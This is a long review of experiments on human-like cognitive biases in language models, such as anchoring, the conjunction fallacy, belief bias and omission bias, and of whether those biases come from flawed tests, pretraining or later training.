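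Banzhaf and Shapley values support a limited causal claim. The researcher removes text from the prompt and observes the result, so the difference is due to the missing text. But comparing two complete prompts with different anchors already shows that the number affects the answer. These values add an average over incomplete prompts, such as one that mentions a wheel stopping but omits the number, and models may respond to such prompts in unusual ways. Behnam Mohammadi also found that seemingly uninformative words can get large Shapley values. Neither measure can distinguish a model that copies the anchor from one that treats it as evidence, because the anchor could get a large value in both cases.

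Huang and colleagues obtained more direct evidence by changing the activations inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They added noise to important tokens and then restored the original activations piece by piece, much as Kim and colleagues did to find the syllogism circuit. The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only before the middle layers, so the team describes anchoring as shallow. The experiment used ten questions and one model. Its method also measures how much a token affects the answer in general, which may differ from how much it pulls the answer towards the anchor.

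Owusu and colleagues used a measure closer to the bias itself. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options, which included the right answer, a low anchor and a high anchor. One had a correct answer of 27 days and anchors of 15 and 49. Before each question, a sentence reported that number as the result of a slot machine. The control prompt replaced the number with a string of X's. They then measured

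m = logit(correct answer) − logit(anchor)

where a logit is the model's raw score for an option. In all four models they tested, the anchor reduced m on average and shifted the expected answer towards itself. Two of the four were base models, so this effect does not depend on instruction tuning.

The team next looked for the connections between components that carry the effect. They ranked the connections by estimated influence, kept the top-ranked ones as they were in the control run, and replaced the rest with activations from the anchored run. Keeping a small share of the connections recovered most of the difference in m. At a cutoff of 5%, about two thirds of the connections for low anchors were also among those for high anchors, and either set worked well for the other kind of anchor. This suggests that a model uses much the same pathway whether the anchor pulls the answer up or down.

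These pathways were concentrated in the earlier layers of Llama, in line with Huang's result, but in the middle and later layers of Qwen.

Part of the effect may come from a tendency to choose a number that has just appeared in the text, because the anchor was always among the answer options and the control prompt had no number. A control with a random number that is not among the options would help separate this tendency from a shift in the model's estimate.

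### Error or evidence

None of these methods shows whether a model is misled by a number or treats it as evidence. To find out, researchers need to keep the number the same and change only its source. AnchorBench, a 2026 benchmark by Borjigin and colleagues, comes closer to this by separating plausible anchors from irrelevant ones.

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, used the same anchors in two versions of the test. The number came from an unrelated random-number generator in one version and from a "reliable reference source" in the other. The high anchor was 1.5 times the true value, and the low anchor was the true value divided by 1.5. Jhang calculated the anchoring index with logarithms, so that it compares ratios.

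When the anchor came from the random generator, Qwen3-8B had an index of about 0.95 if it answered directly. Its estimates were about 2.2 times as high after the high anchor as after the low one, close to the 2.25 ratio between the anchors themselves. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the index was 0.04, or a difference of about 3%. Neither gpt-oss-120b nor Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed a statistically significant effect.

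Some models already knew the answers here too. Jhang took some of the questions from SynAnchors, but three of the six model configurations knew too many of the answers in a preliminary test, so he did not use them for the main anchoring tests. A model that knows the answer can ignore both sources, so testing it doesn't show how it would treat a number when it is unsure.

A decisive experiment would therefore use quantities that the model doesn't know, measure how uncertain it is without an anchor, and vary the reliability of the source in several steps. Probability theory then predicts how far the estimate should move. If the model's uncertainty has variance σ², the source's errors have variance τ², and both follow a normal distribution, the number should get a weight of

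w = σ²/(σ² + τ²)

A perfect reasoner's anchoring index would equal this weight. If the model and the source are equally reliable, the index should be 0.5. If the source's typical error is twice the model's, it should be 0.2. If the number is random, it should be 0.

A model that treats anchors as evidence should roughly follow this pattern, while one that is simply misled should have a similar index for every source, including a random one. Many models may fall in between, with an index that rises with the source's reliability but stays above zero for random numbers. The index for random numbers would then measure the bias.

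The experimenter would also have to check that the model accepts that the number is random, since a number in a question is usually there for a reason. One way would be to have the model run the random-number generator itself before it sees the question. For comparison, people should answer the same questions under the same conditions.

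## Whether the biases survive changes of wording, option order and content

If the biases are artifacts of the tests, they should disappear or change direction unpredictably when researchers rewrite the questions without changing the logic. Some evidence fits this prediction, but the best-known study supporting it also found a strong human-like bias in newly written problems.

### How a test can mislead

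The most familiar risk is contamination, where the model's training data included the test question or something close to it. This probably happened with the vignettes used to test GPT-3.

A model may also favour an option because of its position or label. Suppose it picks the first of two options 70% of the time, whatever they are. If the biased answer comes first in the treatment prompt and second in the control prompt, the model will choose it 70% of the time in the treatment and 30% in the control. The 40-point difference would come from option order but look like a cognitive bias.

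The answer format can also create an apparent preference. If the researcher accepts only a letter, a model that would otherwise have said the question lacks information has to choose one. A single answer also doesn't show whether the model has a stable preference or only a slight one.

### New versions of the Linda problem

People who judge Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller break the conjunction rule:

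P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) ≤ P(A)

If there is a 5% chance that Linda is a bank teller, and a 90% chance that she is a feminist if she is a bank teller, the chance that she is both is 4.5%.

In *A Peek into Token Bias*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) generated hundreds of new problems with this structure from short stories, news reports, symptom lists and celebrity names. In one, Michelle is very hungry and finds her refrigerator empty. The model has to decide whether she is more likely to buy food, or to buy food because she found nothing to eat at home. They also generated invalid syllogisms based on an example from Kahneman: "All roses are flowers. Some flowers fade quickly. Therefore some roses fade quickly."

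They then changed words that should not affect the answer and compared nine models' answers to the two versions of each problem. Let n₁₂ be the number of problems that a model got right only in the original version, and n₂₁ the number it got right only in the altered version. If the change makes no difference, these numbers should be about equal, and the following value should be close to zero:

z = (n₂₁ − n₁₂)/√(n₂₁ + n₁₂)

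This is McNemar's test. It excludes problems that the model got right in both versions or wrong in both, because they give no evidence that the change mattered. With n problems in total, accuracy changes by (n₂₁ − n₁₂)/n.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for four of the models when they answered without a chain of thought. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

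| Change | Problems | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added detail no longer fits the description | 400 | +87.5* | +88.8* | +56.0* | +77.8* |
| "Bob" replaces "Linda" in a solved example | 500 | −19.4* | +0.8 | −16.8* | −47.0* |
| Ordinary name replaces a celebrity's | 100 | +16.0* | +16.0* | +18.0* | +16.0* |
| Synonyms replace "all" and "some" | 200 | −16.5* | −11.0* | −15.5* | +1.5 |
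| Premises cite a reputable source | 200 | −22.5* | −30.5* | +4.5 | +0.5 |

The first row has the largest effects. In an example from the paper, Kai is passionate about preserving his cultural heritage, and the longer option adds either that he joins cultural preservation organisations or that he learns the ukulele. GPT-4o got at least 360 of the 400 problems wrong when the added detail fitted the description and right when it did not.

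Jiang and colleagues count this as evidence against genuine reasoning, but a human-like bias would also produce it. People make the conjunction error because the added detail fits the description, so they should make it less often when the detail doesn't fit. The team generated the problems for the experiment, so GPT-4o could not have memorised the answers. This part of the study is therefore good evidence that the conjunction fallacy in language models is not just an artifact of one famous question.

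The result for "Linda" and "Bob" looks more like an artifact, but the team changed much more than the name. Bob is an environmentalist who may work for a renewable energy company. The correct answer also comes first in the Linda example and second in the Bob example. In four of the five kinds of test problem, as the paper describes them, the correct answer comes first. A model that copied the position of the correct answer from the example would therefore do worse after the Bob example, even if the names had no effect on it.

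The evidence on celebrities is weaker than Jiang and colleagues claim. They write that they rejected the hypothesis of no effect in every case, but their detailed results show a significant effect in only 19 of 54 combinations of model and prompting method. A celebrity's name also carries information. In one problem, the longer option is that Taylor Swift will sell over a million tickets after a failed first show, which fits what most people know about her.

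The changes to the syllogisms are closer to a pure change of wording. Replacing "some flowers" with "a subset of flowers", which means much the same, lowered accuracy in three of the four models in the table. Citing Bloomberg and MIT in the premises lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 30.5 points but raised accuracy by 24.5 points in Claude 3 Sonnet, another of the nine models. The artifact explanation predicts this lack of a consistent direction across models. When the team replaced the reputable sources with disreputable ones, GPT-4 Turbo lost 13 correct answers and gained 13, so the extra words probably affected its answers more than the prestige of the source did.

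Even here, accuracy is an imperfect measure of reasoning, because all the syllogisms follow the same invalid pattern and a model could get every one right by always answering "no". A change in accuracy may only mean that the new wording made the model more likely to answer "yes".

### How memorisation hides a bias or creates one

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) repeats part of this comparison on one model, Jev. Jev had to decide whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group. It answered an original and an edited version of the question 500 times each, with the order of the options reversed for half the responses.

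Jev was right all 500 times on the original version and wrong all 500 times on the edited one. Reversing the options never changed its choice, although the probability it gave to the correct answer in the original version fell from 93.6% to 86.5% when that answer came second. The most likely explanation is that Jev had learned the answer to the famous original, and that this hid its tendency to make the conjunction error. But each version is a single item, so the 1,000 responses don't show how Jev would do on other conjunction problems. The experiment also doesn't repeat the tests with celebrities and syllogisms.

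Memorisation can also cause errors. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) altered the Linda problem so that the description states that she is active in the feminist movement. The options are now that she is a bank teller and that she is active in the feminist movement. The second is certain, but a model that has learned to choose "bank teller" in the original problem may choose it here too. The paper presents a solution by o1 as an example of "reasoning delirium".

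A model could also have memorised the human mistake. Texts about the Linda problem usually report what most people answer, and a model might repeat that answer without any general tendency to misjudge probabilities. A model's answer to the original question, right or wrong, is therefore weak evidence of whether it has the bias.

### Repeated runs and unhuman errors

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, gave seven models twelve classic tasks, including the Linda problem, ten times each. They kept the wording of the original experiments and classified each response by both its answer and its reasoning. An error counted as human-like if it matched the bias the task was designed to show. The table leaves out correct answers with unsound reasoning.

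| Model | Correct, sound reasoning | Human-like error | Other error | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 4.2% | 15.0% | 0% |
| Claude 2 | 55.0% | 12.5% | 21.7% | 0.8% |
| Bard | 35.8% | 8.3% | 32.5% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 29.2% | 21.7% | 44.2% | 0.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 15.0% | 0% | 38.3% | 41.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.0% | 3.3% | 70.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.5% | 16.7% | 60.8% | 0.8% |

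In every model, most errors were not human-like. Claude 2 had the highest proportion of human-like errors, at about 37%. Many of the other errors were mistakes in arithmetic or logic. For example, on a version of Wason's card task about letters and stamps, the reasoning given by Google's Bard identified two letters to turn over, but its final answer named only one.

In Binz and Schulz's study, by contrast, all six of GPT-3's errors on the original vignettes were human-like. One reason for the difference may be that several of the twelve tasks require calculation. The two smaller Llama models never solved any of these with sound reasoning, and a model that can't do the arithmetic will often give a wrong answer that few people would give.

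The same model could also answer a task correctly in one run and illogically in the next. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi call this inconsistency a further kind of irrationality that separates models from people. But they left the models at their default settings, and sampling at a temperature above zero produces some variation by design. People normally answer each of these questions only once, so nobody knows how consistent a person would be over ten attempts with no memory of the earlier ones. The safer conclusion is that a single run is not enough to tell whether a model has a bias.

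The study also included easier versions of three tasks, which people solve more often than the originals. The models generally did better on the easier version of only one task, a question about what a positive AIDS test implies. On the other two, the classic wording may have been easier for the models because it was in their training data. Six of the seven models recognised the Monty Hall problem by name in at least some runs, but only Bard recognised the Linda problem. A model that didn't name a problem may still have seen it in training.

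Llama 2 70B gave no answer in 41.7% of runs. One of its responses to the Linda problem contained an objection to "harmful gender stereotypes" but no choice of option. If a researcher drops such responses or repeats the question until the model chooses, the score covers only the runs that produced an answer.

### Survey wording and spelling mistakes

Surveys offer a different kind of test, because questions about opinions have no correct answer for a model to memorise. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, took questions from a large American opinion survey and changed them in five ways known to affect people's answers:

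- They turned a neutral question into a leading one, such as "Wouldn't you agree that...?" People tend to agree.
- They asked whether something should be forbidden instead of whether it should be allowed. People are less willing to forbid something than to say that it should not be allowed.
- They reversed the options. In written surveys, people favour those near the top.
- They added "don't know" to a scale that already had a middle option. This draws some people without an opinion away from the middle.
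- They removed the middle option, which moves people to the mildest options on either side.

For comparison, the team also made three changes that should not affect people's answers, such as replacing occasional letters or scrambling the middle letters of each word. They asked nine models each question 50 times.

No model's answers shifted in the same direction as people's on all five changes. Some models' answers also changed more in response to misspellings than to the wording that biases people. A leading question raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of choosing the suggested answer by 5.5 percentage points, while misspelling the neutral question lowered that rate by 11.7 to 28.7 points. Without the misspelled versions, the 5.5-point rise would have looked like a small human-like bias.

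Llama 2 70B, a base model, came closest to the human pattern. Its answers shifted in the same direction as people's on every change except "allow" to "forbid". The paper's text reports that misspellings affected this model on three of the five sets of questions, but the full results show only one significant effect in fifteen comparisons. At least one model therefore responded to biased wording without being very sensitive to spelling.

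The result for "allow" and "forbid" is hard to interpret. The score is the percentage of "no" answers to the "allow" question minus the percentage of "yes" answers to the "forbid" question. The three Llama 2 base models scored between −42 and −60, which looks like a strong reversal of the human effect but may just be a preference for the letter A or the word "yes". "No" was option B in the first question and "yes" was option A in the second, so a model that always chose A would score −100 whatever the question was about.

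The measure for option order has a similar problem. Positive scores are supposed to indicate the human preference for the top option, but the formula printed in the paper would not give a positive score to a model that always chose that option, so these results are poor evidence on whether models share the preference.

Tjuatja and colleagues also had to force a choice, repeating each question until the model gave a valid letter. They dropped GPT-4 because it rarely gave one. They did not test people on the altered questions. They assume that people would give the same answers to the misspelled questions, which is plausible, but the research they cite on misspellings concerns how people recognise words, not how they answer surveys.

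### Order effects in larger and smaller models

Psychologists call a preference for early items primacy and a preference for late ones recency. Mina and colleagues (2025) studied both in language models, along with two effects that depend more on how a model learns from text. Common-token bias is a preference for answers that are frequent in the training data. Majority-class bias is a preference for the answer that is most common among solved examples in the prompt. If three of four example reviews are positive, the model becomes more likely to label the next one positive.

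The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of open language models, applies the same approach to all of these except common-token bias. It measures primacy and recency with multiple-choice science questions, and majority-class bias by asking models to classify short texts as positive or negative after four examples. The effects were generally smaller in larger and instruction-tuned models. So if a researcher always puts the biased answer first, a larger model may seem less biased only because position affects it less.

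A human-like order effect can also arise from something other than human text. In *Lost in the Middle* (2025), researchers trained small models to recall lists. A model that processed text from left to right recalled the beginning of the list best, as people often do. T5, which can read the whole input in both directions, was about equally likely to start recalling from any point. The experiment tested memory for lists, not choices between options, but it suggests that some primacy comes from the model's design.

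### New scenarios and balanced orders

Biases still appear when researchers write new test items or reorder the options, which is the main reply to the artifact explanation. Lampinen's team wrote new syllogisms and found belief bias in every model. Jones and Steinhardt swapped the labels and order of the options in the disease problem, and GPT-3 still showed a framing effect. The benchmark with 30,000 tests also used new scenarios and reversed the options in half of them.

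*Is General-Purpose AI Reasoning Sensitive to Data-Induced Cognitive Biases?* (2025) tested models on newly generated software engineering dilemmas. Adding a cue for a bias changed the models' decisions in about 6% to 35% of cases, depending on the bias, and the effect was larger on more complex dilemmas. This fits the view that the biases are real tendencies, since these dilemmas had no published answers for the models to learn.

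These controls have limits. Showing both orders equally often stops a preference for the first option from raising or lowering the average score, but a model that always picks the first option then scores zero, just like a model that ignores the biasing cue. New scenarios also often keep the structure of the famous problem, so a model may recognise a description followed by a short option and a long one even if it has never read about Kai.

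*Meaningless is better* (2024) reports that models reason better when meaningless strings replace the words that induce a bias. Memorised reactions to those words would explain this result, but so would a human-like bias, because a meaningless string can't fit a stereotype of Linda or make a conclusion believable.

### What a test needs to exclude an artifact

The experiments point to several requirements for a convincing test:

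- Researchers need many newly written items for each bias, in varied settings and sentence structures.
- The control and treatment prompts should differ only in the feature expected to cause the bias. Replacing Linda with Bob does not meet this standard if the story and the order of the options also change.
- Every item should appear with each order and labelling of the options, and the researchers should report the results for each order as well as the average.
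- Some items should have the opposite correct answer, so that a model can't succeed by always answering "no" or choosing the less detailed option.
- The model should be able to answer in its own words or decline to choose. Refusals and invalid answers belong in the results.
- Each prompt needs repeated runs at a stated temperature, to separate a strong preference from a slight one.
- The test should include harmless changes, such as synonyms and misspellings. If these move the answers as much as the biasing feature does, the score is not evidence of a specific bias.

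To call the bias human-like, researchers also need people to answer the same items, including the versions with harmless changes.

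## Whether the biases come from pretraining or from later training

Faulty tests can't explain all of the biases. Two papers led by Itay Itzhak, a computer scientist at the Technion in Israel, seem to disagree about which stage of training produces them. The first attributes them to instruction tuning and the second to pretraining.

### Biases before and after instruction tuning

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, testing both for belief bias and two biases that affect choices.

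The decoy effect occurs when people's preference between two options changes because a third, inferior option becomes available. Suppose one phone costs $130 and has a quality rating of 40, while another costs $350 and has a rating of 60. A shop adds a third phone that costs $400 and has a rating of 50. Nobody should want the third phone, because the $350 phone is cheaper and better, but people choose the $350 phone more often when this decoy is available.

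The certainty effect is the extra weight that people give to a guaranteed outcome. People tend to prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, but they also tend to prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. These preferences are inconsistent. If u(x) is the value of x dollars to the chooser and u(0) is 0, the first preference means that

0.20 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000)

Multiplying both sides by four gives 0.80 × u(4,000) > u(3,000), so the same person should also prefer the 80% chance. This holds no matter how cautious the person is.

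The belief-bias test compared arguments about real things, such as diamonds and gems, with arguments about invented ones, such as "zint" and "thade". One score measures how much more often a model accepts valid arguments when their conclusions are believable than when the arguments use invented words. The other measures how much more often it rejects invalid arguments when their conclusions are unbelievable.

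The table shows the scores for three base models and their tuned versions. Positive scores indicate a bias in the same direction as in humans. The GPT-3.5 model is text-davinci-003, which OpenAI also trained on human preferences.

| Bias | GPT-3 (base) | GPT-3.5 | T5 (base) | Flan-T5 | Mistral (base) | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy favours the dearer option | −0.15 | −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
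| Decoy favours the cheaper option | −0.17 | 0.08 | −0.15 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 | 0.21 | −0.03 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.31 |

The tuned models had higher scores for the certainty effect and belief bias in all three families, and every increase was statistically significant except the one in T5's certainty effect. The results for decoys were mixed. Flan-T5 scored −0.18 partly because it almost always chose the more expensive option even without a decoy, so adding one could hardly raise its score.

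The base models' low scores may be misleading, though, because a model that gives every argument the same verdict also scores zero. GPT-3 did something similar in the decoy test, where it almost always chose the last option, whatever it was.

Itzhak and colleagues also tested the base models after showing them a few unrelated examples of the format, such as a choice between a white and a black shirt. Most of the scores stayed low, but Mistral's certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as Mistral-Instruct's score without examples. At least in this case, the base model seems to have had the tendency before instruction tuning. Lampinen's team also found belief bias in larger base models, where instruction tuning made no consistent difference.

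### Swapping the instruction data

In *Planted in Pretraining*, Itzhak and colleagues tried to separate the two stages with an experiment they call cross-tuning:

1. They chose two base models with public training data, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. The original developers had tuned OLMo on Tulu-2 and T5 on Flan, and the resulting models had opposite biases. On valid arguments, for example, the belief score was −0.32 for the tuned OLMo and 0.50 for Flan-T5.
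2. They tuned each base model on its original instruction data three times. Each run had a different random seed, which changes the order of the examples and the starting values of the weights being trained.
3. They swapped the datasets and repeated the three runs, which gave twelve models in total.
4. They measured 32 biases in these twelve models and the two original tuned ones. Each model's scores form a list of 32 numbers, called a bias vector.
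5. They grouped the 14 vectors by base model and then by instruction data, and measured which grouping put similar vectors together.

One of their measures was the silhouette score. If a is a model's average distance from the others in its group, and b is its average distance from the models in the other group, its silhouette is

(b − a)/max(a, b)

The average over all models is close to 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap. It was 0.104 for the grouping by base model, 0.028 for the grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random groupings. Only the grouping by base model was significantly better than chance. An algorithm given no information about how the models were trained formed two groups that also scored 0.104.

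A more detailed analysis used 6,000 scores per model, one for each scenario. Grouping the models by base model gave a silhouette of 0.066, and grouping them by instruction data gave 0.034. Both were significant, so the instruction data also had a detectable effect.

The team repeated this analysis on six models that other groups had built from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, using either Tulu-2 or another dataset, ShareGPT. The silhouette score was 0.096 when the models were grouped by base model and 0.014 when they were grouped by instruction data.

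The full results also show that different biases behaved differently. The table gives the average over three seeds for three of the 32 biases.

| Base model and instruction data | Framing | Belief bias, valid arguments | Loss aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo with Tulu-2 | 0.52 | −0.20 | 0.19 |
| OLMo with Flan | 0.47 | −0.23 | −0.09 |
| T5 with Tulu-2 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| T5 with Flan | 0.11 | 0.10 | −0.02 |

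The framing and belief scores depended on the base model and hardly changed with the instruction data, while the reverse was true of loss aversion. With 32 biases, one could vary with the instruction data by chance, but the loss-aversion scores are a reason not to assume that every bias has the same origin.

### How strong the evidence for pretraining is

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that the biases come mainly from pretraining. Their results suggest that the base model matters more than the instruction data, but the groups of models overlap heavily. The average distance between two models with the same base was 1.183, about 11% less than the 1.327 between two models with different bases. The significance test also shuffled the 14 models as if they were independent, although most were repeated runs of four combinations of base model and instruction data.

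Besides having learned from different text, T5 is larger than OLMo and, unlike OLMo, can read its input in both directions. Either difference could affect the biases, so an effect of the base model is not necessarily an effect of human text. OLMo's belief score on valid arguments was also in the opposite direction from the human one. Its original tuned version accepted fewer valid arguments and rejected more invalid ones when they used real words, possibly because real words made it more likely to answer "invalid".

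Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B are a better pair, because they have the same size and similar designs. But one laboratory tuned all three Mistral models and two other groups tuned the Llama models, so the effect of the base model can't be separated from the effect of the tuning method. The sample is also too small for a significance test, because there are only ten ways to split six models into two groups of three, and even the best possible result would occur by chance one time in ten.

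The main experiment may also understate the effect of instruction data, because its fine-tuning was light. The team used LoRA, which trains a much smaller set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. The reproduced models kept most of the original tuned models' gains on MMLU, a test of knowledge, but their bias scores correlated only moderately with those of the originals, at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. Flan-T5's belief score on valid arguments was 0.50, while its reproductions averaged 0.10. OLMo's score for the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more because one owns it, went from −0.01 to −0.55.

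Some scores depended heavily on the random seed. When the team tuned T5 on Flan three times, the in-group bias scores were −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67. Researchers who tune a model only once could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the data.

### How both papers can be right

The two papers measured different things. Suppose a tuned model's bias score is

s = c + p + d + e

where c is the average score of all tuned models, p is the difference made by the base model, d is the difference made by the choice of instruction data, and e is random variation. Cross-tuning compares the sizes of p and d. *Instructed to Bias* compares the whole score with that of a model that has had no instruction tuning at all.

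If c is 0.30, p is ±0.10 and d is ±0.03, tuned models will score between 0.17 and 0.43, before random variation. All of them will look more biased than a base model that scores zero, as in the first paper, but most of the differences between them will come from their base models, as in the second paper.

Neither paper shows whether tuning creates the bias or reveals one that was already there. On their project page, Itzhak and colleagues write that the biases are "surfaced, not introduced, by finetuning". They infer this "latent bias" in the base models from the tuned models, since the base models' scores were almost all close to zero. Before tuning, OLMo scored 0.00 for the certainty effect and 0.04 and 0.00 for the two belief measures. A base model with no bias of its own could also influence the result by affecting what the model learns from the instruction data.

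### Following a bias through the stages of training

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) provide the most direct evidence that tuning can reveal an existing tendency. They added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a user's remark "I think the answer is B", and counted how often models switched from a correct answer to the suggested one. Switching to the suggested answer resembles anchoring, but it is not one of the classic biases from psychology.

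One study tested six base models and their tuned versions in both plain text and the chat format, which marks the turns of the user and the assistant. In the chat format, four of the base models rarely answered correctly. They had few correct answers to abandon, so tuning seemed to make models easier to mislead. In plain text, the base models often followed the misleading cues, and tuning significantly reduced how often this happened in four of the six pairs. In OLMo-2, the rate rose from 33% to 43% after tuning, but whether the increase was significant depended on the scoring method. *Instructed to Bias* did not use a chat format for its base models, so this result doesn't directly explain their low bias scores, but it shows how a model that can't do the task may seem unbiased.

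The team then tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no misleading cues. In the chat format, the tuned model followed misleading cues at least as often as a version tuned on 939,000 examples. Even 200 examples of computer code had nearly the same effect. These small datasets probably taught the model to answer in the chat format, where an existing tendency could show, rather than teaching it to follow cues. However, the models tuned on them answered only about half of the questions correctly without a cue, compared with 73% for the fully tuned version, and a model that is less sure of its answers may be easier to mislead.

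In three of the models, Gupta and colleagues also restored the outputs of just eight attention heads to their values without the cue, which reversed 69% to 92% of the changed answers. When they replaced key weights in such heads of the tuned models with those of the base models, cues changed the tuned models' answers about as often as before, so those weights did not explain the difference between base and tuned models.

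Later training strengthened the tendency. The models' final training stage rewards answers that a computer can check. In 12 of 13 tests, cues raised the probability of the suggested wrong answer by more after this stage than before it. Meta and the developers of Tulu-3 started from the same base model, but cues had an effect about 15 percentage points smaller on Meta's version. Because pretraining was identical, that difference must come from post-training.

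Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, tested all the public stages of Olmo-3-7B for a different tendency, repeating one answer to open questions that have many good answers. They asked questions such as "Choose a random popular butterfly" and called the model biased if it gave the same answer more than 65% of the time. They then put each question into 30 everyday situations to see whether the answer stayed the same.

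The model was biased on 17.8% of the questions after pretraining, 35.8% after instruction tuning, 46.2% after preference training and 51.5% after the final stage of reinforcement learning. But the share of questions on which the model also kept its favourite answer in the new situations rose only from 9.8% after pretraining to 12.6% at the end. Almost all of the increase in bias came from answers that depended on the wording.

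These persistent answers were also more likely to match the base model's top answer, which Vo and colleagues take as a sign that they come from pretraining. That is plausible, but a match doesn't prove it, because the monarch is a very well-known butterfly and a model could learn to name it in pretraining or in later training.

Repeating one answer is different from a cognitive bias, and post-training may increase such repetition just by making models more consistent. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) compared base and post-trained models on predicting people's views, and reports that post-training greatly reduced the variation in the models' answers but increased their systematic error.

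Greater consistency can also make a cognitive bias look larger. Suppose a base model picks the biased option 55% of the time with the treatment prompt and 45% of the time with the control prompt, so its bias score, the difference between the two, is 0.10. If post-training multiplies the log-odds of each choice by five, these figures become 73% and 27%, and the score rises to 0.46, although the model still favors the same option under each prompt. This would affect studies that sample answers, but it can't explain the results of *Instructed to Bias*, which used each model's most probable answer.

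### Moral dilemmas and the answer "no"

The best evidence that post-training creates a bias comes from moral dilemmas. People often show omission bias, a preference for doing nothing even when acting would have better consequences. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared omission bias in people and models.

In the first study, a representative sample of 285 Americans and four models responded to 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report unethical practices at work. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 Instruct. The models' answers favored inaction more strongly than people's did. In nine further problems that set self-interest against the common good, the models' answers were more altruistic than people's.

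A bias toward inaction is easy to confuse with a bias toward the word "no", because "no" usually means doing nothing. To separate them, Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas for a second study with 474 people. In an example from the news site 404 Media, someone is on an important call when a roommate has a serious problem. The question in one version is whether to leave the call and help, and in the other it is whether to stay on the call. A model biased only toward inaction should answer "no" to the first and "yes" to the second, while a model biased toward "no" will answer "no" to both, which is contradictory.

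Most of the models showed both this yes-no bias and omission bias, but people did not show the yes-no bias. A third study, with 491 people and everyday dilemmas from Reddit, found both biases in the models again.

*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the fourth study, which looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the version that Meta tuned as a chatbot, and Centaur, which other researchers had tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed strong omission and yes-no biases. Maier blames these biases on training that rewards what the company and its users consider good behaviour in a chatbot.

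Including Centaur strengthens the comparison between the base model and the chatbot. The base model might have seemed unbiased because it couldn't handle the questions, but Centaur was trained to answer questions like these. However, Centaur learned to predict people's choices, and people don't have the yes-no bias, so its training might have removed a tendency that the chatbot training revealed. The comparison also covers only one family of models and doesn't show which part of the chatbot training was responsible.

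The yes-no bias may not be a moral bias at all. *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (2026) attributes it to the way the question is presented. It describes a model's choice with the formula

P = σ((θ ± m)/s)

where P is the probability of choosing a given action, θ is how far the model leans towards that action, m is the effect of the wording, s sets how decisive the model is, and σ converts any number into a probability. If θ is 1, m is 2 and s is 1, the model chooses the action 95% of the time under one wording and 27% under the other. Its view of the dilemma, θ, is the same in both cases. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, similarly found that merely changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could affect moral judgments.

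Omission bias also varies between post-trained models. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that, when asked 1,000 times whether to pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley, OpenAI's GPT-4o said "yes" in 41.5% of its answers and o1-mini in 99.2%. When asked whether to push a man off a footbridge, they said "yes" in 0% and 40.1% of answers, respectively. "Yes" meant action in both questions, so these figures don't separate omission bias from any preference for saying "no". But they show that post-training does not always produce a strong preference for inaction.

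### What would settle the question

The most informative experiment would pretrain several copies of the same architecture on different text. One copy could learn from ordinary web text and another from the same text without passages that contain a particular reasoning error. The belief bias experiment mentioned earlier would work the same way. The researchers would then give every copy the same post-training, with several random seeds. If human text causes the bias, the copies should differ in how strongly they show it, both before and after post-training. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining a model on different text but rejected it as too expensive. Smaller models would be cheaper, but they might not be capable enough to show the biases.

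The reverse experiment would start from one base model and vary the post-training. Comparing Meta's model with Tulu-3 is a simple version of this, but their post-training differs in many ways. Changing one part at a time, such as the instruction data or the preference judgments, would show which parts affect the biases.

Researchers could also measure the classic biases at many points during pretraining. *CxMP* (2026) did this for errors in understanding grammatical constructions, using saved versions of OLMo-2. The model's reliance on shallow shortcuts was low at first, then rose, and gradually declined towards the end of training. If framing or the certainty effect followed the same course, researchers who tested only the final base model would miss the bias that pretraining had created and then removed.

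All of these experiments need a format that the model can handle at every stage of training. Researchers should first check that the model answers simple control questions correctly, and count a low bias score as evidence only if it does.

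## Whether scale and longer reasoning remove the biases

Larger models generally show less bias on trick questions that have a single right answer, and models that reason before answering show less still. The evidence for improvement is much weaker on choices and judgments that no calculation can settle.

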